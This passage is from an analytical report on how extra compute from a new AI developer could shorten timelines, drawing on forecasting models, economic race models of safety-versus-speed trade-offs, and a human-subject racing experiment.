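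If data accounts for much of the progress in methods, an entrant can buy more of that progress than it first appears. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by mid-2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Ho estimates that better methods and data together now reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He thinks data and scale-dependent methods both matter, but that data better explains the past year, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

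### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The studies are weakest on reasoning models, which best explain the faster progress since 2024. Mertens and colleagues left out ten of these models because the data did not include the compute they use while answering. Adding them made frontier progress less dependent on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023. Their paper cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, but at a much higher cost per answer.

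SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement at the leading laboratory came from work done after pre-training. Compute may still have been important, because in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt each problem many times.

Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks the benefit of reinforcement learning probably grows with scale. Nobody has published a curve for this like the one for LSTMs and transformers. The experiment needed to produce one would be hard to design, because the results of reinforcement learning depend on every earlier stage of training. Epoch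 AI says companies disclose too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to estimate a trend.

An entrant can also use its chips to let a finished model reason for longer, which substitutes for more training up to a point. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. A company with many chips can therefore improve its results without training a record-sized model, but every answer then requires the extra compute.

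## Forecasting models: how many months extra compute saves

The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Its date for transformative AI depends partly on how much somebody is willing to pay for a single training run. Anyone can use a forecast like this to estimate how many months an entrant's money would save, by changing the spending and seeing how far the date moves.

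### Cotra's spending assumption

Cotra's forecast compares the compute that a transformative model would need with the compute that somebody could buy. She based her estimates of the compute needed on biology. Her lowest starting point was roughly 10^24 operations, which is what a human brain performs in 32 years, and her highest was roughly 10^41, which is what all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She put most weight on neural networks that use about as much computation as a brain. As Epoch AI explains, she also gave a 10% chance that all her estimates were far too low. In her forecast, the compute needed falls every year as methods improve.

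The compute available is the money spent on the largest training run multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Cotra expected that run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling roughly every two years until it reached the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a little above what the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme cost at their height. She estimated a 50% chance that the available compute would be enough to train a transformative model by 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

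Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison, concludes that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected methods to become 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's data show a gain of 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year.

She based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought a benchmark that many researchers were trying to beat would improve faster than the abilities she cared about. Even without that adjustment, efficiency improves only 1.7-fold a year. Image recognition was a poor guide because researchers had already made the easy improvements there, while many remained to be made in frontier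 language models.

Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra's assumptions implied. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about three quarters of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which she left out.

Astral Codex Ten puts the distance to be covered at about twelve factors of ten. At the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra expected, each factor of ten takes 22 months and the whole distance takes 22 years. At the actual rate of 10.7-fold, each takes 12 months and the whole distance takes 12 years. A one-off tenfold increase in spending removes one factor of ten, so it saves 22 months at the expected rate but only 12 at the actual rate.

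Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra used fixed numbers for chip prices and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. As a result, her forecast gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Estimates of months saved have the same weakness because they divide by the same uncertain growth rates.

### Davidson's feedback loop

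In Cotra's forecast, methods improve at the same pace regardless of who funds the work. A new entrant can buy a larger final training run, but its experiments have no effect on the forecast.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) relaxed this assumption. His framework, also developed for Open Philanthropy, has capabilities rise with training compute and with work on algorithms. AI systems can do some of that work once they are good enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date about ten years earlier, to 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he replaced the inputs with Epoch AI's newer numbers.

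Davidson mainly wanted to know how quickly the last stages would pass. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Such feedback does not necessarily lengthen an entrant's head start. If an entrant brings the 20% stage forward by six months and progress then follows the path it would have followed anyway, the 100% stage also comes six months early. This holds however steep the path is, although a steeper path means a larger difference in capability at any given date between the scenarios with and without the entrant. The head start shrinks if later progress depends partly on things the entrant didn't speed up, such as chip design.

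### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues work with an observable quantity, METR's time horizon, so they don't have to estimate how much compute a transformative model needs. Their model starts from the assumption that the horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier for better methods. F can be any smooth function. Comparing growth rates on the two sides gives

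growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold growth.

The next step uses their equation for ideas, in which methods eventually improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a laboratory's R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes

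growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and R&D compute both grew at steady rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth will be proportional to the growth of compute. To forecast, Whitfill and colleagues need only the ratio of the two past growth rates, which they calculated for OpenAI because it had the longest record. They estimated its R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesses about which chips it used and how well it used them.

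Compute and the time horizon could both grow steadily without one causing the other, and the number of researchers was growing at the same time. Whitfill and colleagues also tested the case where both compute and researchers contribute to progress. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% rather than 50%. The effect is smaller if staff numbers grow faster. With threefold staff growth, which is at the top of recent estimates for leading laboratories, and fourfold compute growth, their equation gives a cut of about 36%.

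### The test on Llama and Qwen

The theory predicts that, among models trained with the same methods, horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred the horizon from benchmark scores for most of the 30 data points. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

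A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. This may be partly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude in compute, but only two model families, neither of them reasoning models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the fit decisive. The remaining curvature could also matter a great deal. When they allowed γ to decline as compute grows, the delay to one-week tasks from slower compute growth rose from two years to seven.

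Their estimate of γ is 0.454, so a training run with ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill also worked on, uses a similar slope for the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its figures, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, and the record has been rising by 14 points a year. The slope comes from a comparison across different models, so it may include some of the benefit of better methods.

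The table converts these slopes into months saved by making a training run ten times larger than it would otherwise have been, assuming methods improve at the same pace.

| Basis of the estimate | Months saved |
|---|---|
| Effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected | 22 |
| Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year | 12 |
| Whitfill and colleagues' slope, horizon doubling every seven months | 11 |
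| Whitfill and colleagues' slope, horizon doubling every four months | 6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues' slope, ECI rising 14 points a year | 13 |

Apart from Cotra's superseded figure, the estimates range from six months to a little over a year. If the laboratory also ran ten times as many experiments, the two figures from Whitfill and colleagues' model would nearly double, to about 21 and 12 months, once the better methods had arrived.

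### Projected delays and a worked example

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues projected from the long-run trend that AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. When they replaced the compute trend with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the date moved to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

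These dates assume that the horizon doubles every seven months, but it has since grown faster. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one month 13.5 months later, in about May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A slowdown in 2028 would then delay only longer tasks or more reliable performance.

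In the same example, if the logarithmic growth rate of R&D compute halved immediately, from fourfold to twofold annual growth, the 3.4 doublings would take 27 months. If the rate instead rose by a quarter, to about 5.7-fold annual growth, they would take 10.8 months, which is 2.7 months less than at fourfold growth.

The extra compute needed for this is modest at first. After 10.8 months of faster growth, the leading laboratory would have 37% more R&D compute than it otherwise would. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, 37% more R&D compute would cost about $9 billion a year at unchanged chip prices. A new entrant would have to spend much more because it would first have to match the leader.

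The saving would probably also be smaller than 2.7 months. The proportional rule gives long-run growth rates, but Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods take some months to get even halfway to their new rate. Because the example lasts less than a year, this delay would remove much of the saving.

### A US national project

A government could spend more than the example assumes. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates what would happen if the United States pooled its private AI computing and invested as much as it did in its largest past projects. At its height, the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of American GDP, a share equal to $244 billion a year in 2025.

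They calculated that three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. They also made an estimate from Nvidia's projected chip sales to American buyers, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure was 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the compute of Grok 3. Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could find this power by giving the project first claim on new gas-fired plants.

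Berg and Ho estimate that the project's training run would come about two years ahead of schedule, but the lead depends on how fast private companies would otherwise increase their training compute. At fourfold annual growth from Grok 3, companies would reach the same compute in August 2029, 20 months after the project. At fivefold growth, they would reach it around January 2029, about a year after the project.

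A project two years ahead in compute is also less than two years ahead in capability. If compute grows fourfold a year, a two-year lead means having 16 times as much. If better methods make compute 3.5 times as effective each year, with or without the project, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and having 16 times as much compute saves about one year. The project would save more time if its experiments made methods improve faster.

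According to Berg and Ho, pooling the compute that already existed would have made the largest project four to five times bigger, which would have advanced scaling by about a year. This implies that dividing the chips among several companies delayed the largest possible run by the same amount.

Private companies have been concentrating their chips without a government's help. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, the product of 2.25-fold growth in the world's supply of chips and 1.5-fold growth in the company's share of them. That share cannot rise forever, and if it stopped rising and nothing else changed, the horizon's growth would slow by a third under the proportional rule.

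The Apollo-sized budget no longer looks exceptional. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about three times as much in 2026, though not all on AI. Dean's forecast, which seemed aggressive in April 2025, was for $600 billion of AI data centre spending worldwide in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Spending is now approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year, one year ahead of that forecast.

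Another $244 billion would therefore add only a third to the four companies' spending. If compute also rose by a third, the increase would equal two and a half months of growth at the fourfold rate. The project could still have far more research compute than any single laboratory if it used all its chips for research. Frontier laboratories' R&D uses less than a quarter of the world's AI compute, so $244 billion a year would pay for about as much R&D compute as the five largest laboratories have combined. Most of the acceleration would come from using the chips for research, and less from the size of the budget.

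Some steps must also be done in order, however much a project spends. Berg and Ho warn that developers make trial runs at increasing scale before they risk a very large one, and suspect this is one reason GPT-4.5 took longer than OpenAI expected. Suppose a project reached 500 times Grok 3's compute in three runs, each about eight times larger than the last. If each run takes 100 days and the developers need six months between runs to study the results and prepare, the third would finish 22 months after the first began, even if the project bought all its chips on the first day.

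### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The proportional rule does not easily explain the acceleration of 2024. In most recent estimates, the horizon grows roughly eightfold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 1.6 times as fast as the 3.6-fold trend since 2019. If compute were the cause, its growth should have sped up by the same factor on that scale, from fourfold to about 9.5-fold a year. METR's estimate of 17-fold annual growth since 2024 would require compute to grow 21-fold a year.

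This did not happen. OpenAI's computing capacity grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.4-fold in 2025, and the largest known training run hardly grew after Grok 3. Cunningham and colleagues point out that little data exists on training compute since 2024, but a jump large enough to fit the rule would have required far more chips than the laboratories had.

A more plausible explanation is that reasoning models raised γ or improved methods in a way that the ideas equation does not capture. In either case, the worked example needs a second version, which assumes that only the old trend of one doubling every seven months depends on compute and that the additional progress since 2024 would continue without compute growth. Under this assumption, if compute growth is halved, going from 16 to 167 hours takes 19 months, compared with 27 in the first version. If compute growth is a quarter higher, it takes 11.8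 months, which saves 1.7 months, compared with 2.7 in the first version.

This version probably goes too far, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute and laboratories needed many experiments to make it work. The true saving may be between the two figures. Both are only weeks or a few months, because the milestone is about a year away and faster growth has little time to accumulate.

### When AI systems do the research

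The proportional rule also leaves out the possibility that AI systems quickly improve AI software on existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this effect would have to be for progress to accelerate with the number of researchers and amount of compute held constant.

In their model, better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better methods. Each step has a strength, and progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than one:

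return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the first at 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. For the third they use 6.5, the same slope that gives the 15 points in the table above. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make a laboratory's research about 15% more productive.

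The best available evidence suggests a lower figure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI in engineering work. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

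They do not expect the figure to stay at 9%, because newer models seem to add more to research per point than older ones. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold still increases the effect of an entrant's experiments. With the 9% figure, the product of the three strengths is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in methods then leads to research that adds another 0.56%, which in turn adds about 0.3%, and the total approaches 2.3%. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would lower the total to between 1.2% and 1.4%. However, the loop also speeds up the progress that would happen without the entrant, so the larger effect does not necessarily save more months.

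The proportional rule would fail above the threshold, because a laboratory could keep accelerating with constant compute. A rival that bought more chips would affect the date of transformative AI mainly by changing when somebody crossed the threshold. An entrant that brought the crossing forward by three months could bring all later developments forward by about three months.

An acceleration might also be brief. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and observe that agents have so far made only the easiest improvements. Agents may also be good at only part of the work. Suppose that a training run consists of two processes that use equal compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, the whole run becomes only twice as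 efficient.

Compute could also become more important in this situation. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some methods work best at large scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of methods. As long as A is smaller than T, better methods raise capability. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries have no effect until somebody trains a larger model. If this were even roughly true, automated researchers would soon discover more than the available chips could put to use, and an entrant with a very large data centre could speed up progress by making those discoveries usable.

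Automated research also needs chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, or $150,000 over 250 working days. If 3,000 researchers each spent that much, the total would be $450 million a year, still a small part of OpenAI's compute budget. If use kept growing at anything like the recent rate, though, these agents would soon compete with training runs and experiments for chips, and a company that bought more compute would in effect be adding researchers.

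## Economic models and experiments: does another competitor speed up the race?

Forecasting models represent an entrant as an addition to total compute. But an entrant can also change how its rivals behave, and economists have built models of technology races to study how.

A new competitor's effect on the speed of the race depends on whether it adds to the industry's resources, by paying for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, or only takes chips and researchers from rivals. Most real entrants do some of both, and people who argue about competition in AI often don't say which they mean.

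### More teams and less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage.

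The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

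s = μ / (e·n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

The model has no dates, but the winning score gives a rough idea of speed. Each new team brings its own capability, so adding teams adds resources. The most capable team has an average capability of 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.83 when there are five. Subtracting the safety levels gives average winning scores of 0.17 for two teams and 0.63 for five. About a third of the increase comes from the better chance that at least one team is very capable, and the rest comes from teams cutting corners on safety.

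Extra teams can also make the race safer. If capability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. They are less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also found that additional players reduce recklessness. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors and doesn't grow as more join. A year later, Polborn and two other economists reached the opposite conclusion from different assumptions.

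### Dividing a fixed pool

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, but delays AGI's arrival. If the same resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. The industry's total speed rises, and so does the risk that AGI causes doom when it arrives.

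They also found that once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and doom means a loss of 300 for every firm. At a 30% risk of doom, the winner's expected payoff is 70 − 90 = −20. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI at the same risk expects −90. Each firm would therefore rather win the race than lose it, though it would be better off still if nobody built AGI. The winner's expected payoff turns negative once the risk passes 25%, so if each extra firm raises the risk, a large enough number of firms pushes it past that point. Dziuda told her university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

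*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result with a method economists use to value the option of delaying an investment. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms invest at a projected loss.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI nearer. Below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous.

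These results also cover an entrant that brings as many resources as each existing firm has. Its arrival has the same effect as dividing the existing pool among one more firm, then topping up every firm to the original amount per firm. Both steps bring AGI nearer. The result is less certain for an entrant that only divides the pool, because it depends on the firms' efforts adding up. If ten small laboratories achieve much less than one large one with the same chips, the waste could outweigh the shift from safety to speed.

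### Gan's model of the final stretch

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers of months on a race like this. His model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this stretch according to

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε

K is a laboratory's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on research to make AI more capable. The exponent ε is 1/2, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) is the help that AI gives to research, which grows tenfold from start to finish. A laboratory that spends half of its compute on research takes about 15 months to get halfway and 18 months to finish.

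In Gan's calibration, going slower lowers the total danger because it gives safety research more time. Laboratories still race, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the future profits of all of them, so when one of three equal laboratories speeds up, the other two bear two thirds of the expected loss. Second, arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of becoming the commercial leader, although the industry as a whole gains nothing from a change in who leads.

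Gan expresses both motives as a threshold. A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces its cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three, the threshold is just r, or 0.25 points, because no laboratory gains on another.

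| Scenario | Compute spent on research | Months to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 |
| Three laboratories, common rule | 0.06% | 69 |
| Three laboratories, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 |

The 18 months is an assumption, and only the 69 months is a result of Gan's model. He took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe that goes with it and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He then chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half of their compute on research. He acknowledges that these inputs are judgments, and nobody has estimated them from data. The 69-month path is close to a pause, with 0.06% of compute going to research. If the chance of catastrophe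 at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows 0.72% of compute, and the stretch takes about 48 months.

In the table, adding a third laboratory brings arrival forward by almost ten months, and adding a fourth brings it forward by another 3.4 months. A fifth makes no difference, because the others have already moved every chip they can into research. Each laboratory works alone with its own chips, so a newcomer's chips don't help the others. The entire speedup comes from existing laboratories moving compute from customers to research in response to the extra competition.

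Even the direction of this effect depends on whether Gan assumes that another laboratory makes the industry more dangerous at a given pace. In his main version, total danger at a given pace is the same with two laboratories or five, so each contributes less when another joins. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, his formula gives a threshold of 8.0 points for four laboratories, slightly below the 8.3 for three. The fourth laboratory then slows the others a little, though total danger still rises in the cases he calculated.

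### What more compute saves in Gan's model

Gan also derived a formula for how the arrival time T depends on the amount of research:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε · (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T₀ is the original 18 months, x₀ is the original research share and x is the new share. (x·K)^ε doubles every 12 months and γ is its growth rate, so e^(γT₀) = 2^(18/12) ≈ 2.83.

If a laboratory halves its research compute, (x₀/x)^ε becomes √2. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1.41 × 1.83 = 3.59, and T is 12 × log₂(3.59) = 22.1 months. Doubling research compute gives 1 + 1.83/1.41 = 2.29 and an arrival time of 14.4 months. A laboratory that already spends half of its compute on research would need new chips to double it, unless it gave up customers and safety work altogether.

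So doubling research compute saves 3.6 months, and halving it adds 4.1. The effect is modest partly because of the square root and partly because compute keeps growing, so a slower laboratory does its later research with more chips. A tenfold increase saves about ten months, which is within the forecasting models' range of six months to a little over a year for a tenfold larger training run. If research were proportional to compute (ε = 1) and the original stretch still took 18 months, doubling compute would save five months instead of 3.6.

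An entrant can also start late and still finish first, bringing the arrival date forward. Under the same equations, an entrant that always has twice the leader's research compute finishes first if it starts less than 7.4 months after the leader. The early months count for less because most of the research takes place near the end, when both laboratories have far more chips.

The formula also shows what happens when an entrant only divides the existing chips. Suppose three equal laboratories become four, each with three quarters of the compute that each of the three had. If they still spend half of it on research, the stretch takes 19.7 months instead of 18. To bring it back to 18, they would have to raise the research share from half to two thirds.

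Cutting safety research would not free enough compute for that increase. Gan assumes that safety research gets 5% of compute, and moving all of it to capability research would still leave the arrival time at 19.1 months. The laboratories would also have to take chips from customers. If they devoted 95% of their compute to research, they would finish in 16.1 months despite the division. Safety involves more than compute, so a laboratory could also save time by testing its models less before using them.

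### Reasons to hold back

A competitor doesn't always make a firm hurry. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the danger stays the same or grows as that gap widens.

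Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 40% a year if both raced at full speed, and by 20% if both paced themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge. If racing carries a danger of more than about 20% a year, both do better by pacing. They may still race, because each profits from getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh found that, of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when the danger is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

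In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. The leader advances as far ahead of safety knowledge as it prefers, then waits for safety or its rival to catch up. An entrant that trails the leader therefore won't necessarily make the leader go faster. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that stops pacing can build a larger lead before the other responds. Secretive entrants could therefore do more to restart a race than one would expect from their resources. But the model has only two firms, so it can't show what a third would do.

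Firms may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) analyses two firms that each choose whether to release an AI product now or later. The product may be unsafe. Releasing it reveals whether it is, while a firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests. The first to release gains a larger market share. Because the two products rely on similar technology, one firm's release also provides evidence about the safety of the other's product.

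When the chance of an unsafe product is fairly low, competition can make both firms release too early. At a higher chance, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even if their joint profits would be higher with both on the market. At a still higher chance, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. In some cases, fear of missing out leads both firms to release early because each expects the other to, though both would wait if each expected the other to wait.

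Google was cautious before ChatGPT and hurried afterwards, which fits this pattern but also fits Branwen's explanation that large companies feared bad publicity. Choi and colleagues modelled only the release of existing technology. An early release can bring in money for the next model, but by itself it doesn't make that model easier to build.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, participants chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds,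 then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a 90% maximum risk as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The clearest finding is that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.002). For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half of the time, this raises the probability to 65% and the average speed from 1.25 to 1.32 steps a round, an increase of about 6%.

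The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out each participant's first choice. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficients imply slightly more Unsafe choices with a larger lead.

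The experiment also can't show what an additional competitor does, since every race had exactly two players. Participants also couldn't drop out. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites a model in which competitors that learn they are far behind may give up, and another in which overestimating a rival leads to too much investment in capability. A company that sees a competitor pull ahead could react either way. The experiment is best read as modest evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, even when they endanger only themselves.

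### What the models leave out

In Gan's model, each laboratory has to make every discovery itself. If three of them merged, kept spending half of their compute on research and lost nothing in the merger, his formula gives an arrival time of 12.5 months instead of 18. But the merged laboratory would have no rival, and in the model it would then choose to go much more slowly. Which effect is larger depends on who runs the project. A government that merged laboratories to win an international race would benefit from the pooled chips and still be under pressure to hurry.

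Some methods only become useful at large scale, which gives large projects a further advantage that the square root in Gan's equation leaves out. Epoch AI's estimate that pooling American compute would have advanced the largest training run by about a year also suggests an advantage for large projects. But a single project can commit everyone to a mistaken idea. A merged laboratory in 2019, for example, might not have tried scaling language models as soon as OpenAI did. Separate laboratories duplicate each other's work, but they also try different approaches.

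Leaked ideas reduce the duplication. Gan found that in the extreme case, where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. But he defined the shared research effort as the laboratories' average, so in his model three laboratories that publish everything advance no faster than one. If their efforts added up, they would finish in 12.5 months at the original research share, the same as the merged laboratory.

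Real leaks are too slow and incomplete to remove the motive to race. Other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI, and all of them kept competing. Such leaks probably speed up the industry, because followers can build on the leader's discoveries while the leader still gains from a few months' head start. They also make an entrant's own discoveries more valuable to the industry than Gan's model allows.

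His equation leaves out researchers. An entrant that hires them away from the leader could slow the leader down even while adding new chips to the industry. If departures cut the leader's research productivity by a tenth, it would arrive in 19.2 months instead of 18. To make up for the loss with compute alone, the leader would need about 23% more. The entrant might still finish first if the researchers it hired achieve more with its larger budget.

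Gan also gives his laboratories no income from customers, so they lose nothing by turning customers away. Real laboratories need revenue, and investors who expect it to grow, to pay for their next chips. OpenAI reduced the share of its compute that went to research and development in 2025, even as its competitors caught up. The main version of Gan's model predicts the opposite response to stronger competition. One company's change over one year is weak evidence, and OpenAI's research compute still rose because its total compute grew so fast. But the change suggests that companies also compete by serving more customers, which takes chips away from research in the short run but brings in money to buy more later.

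## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect

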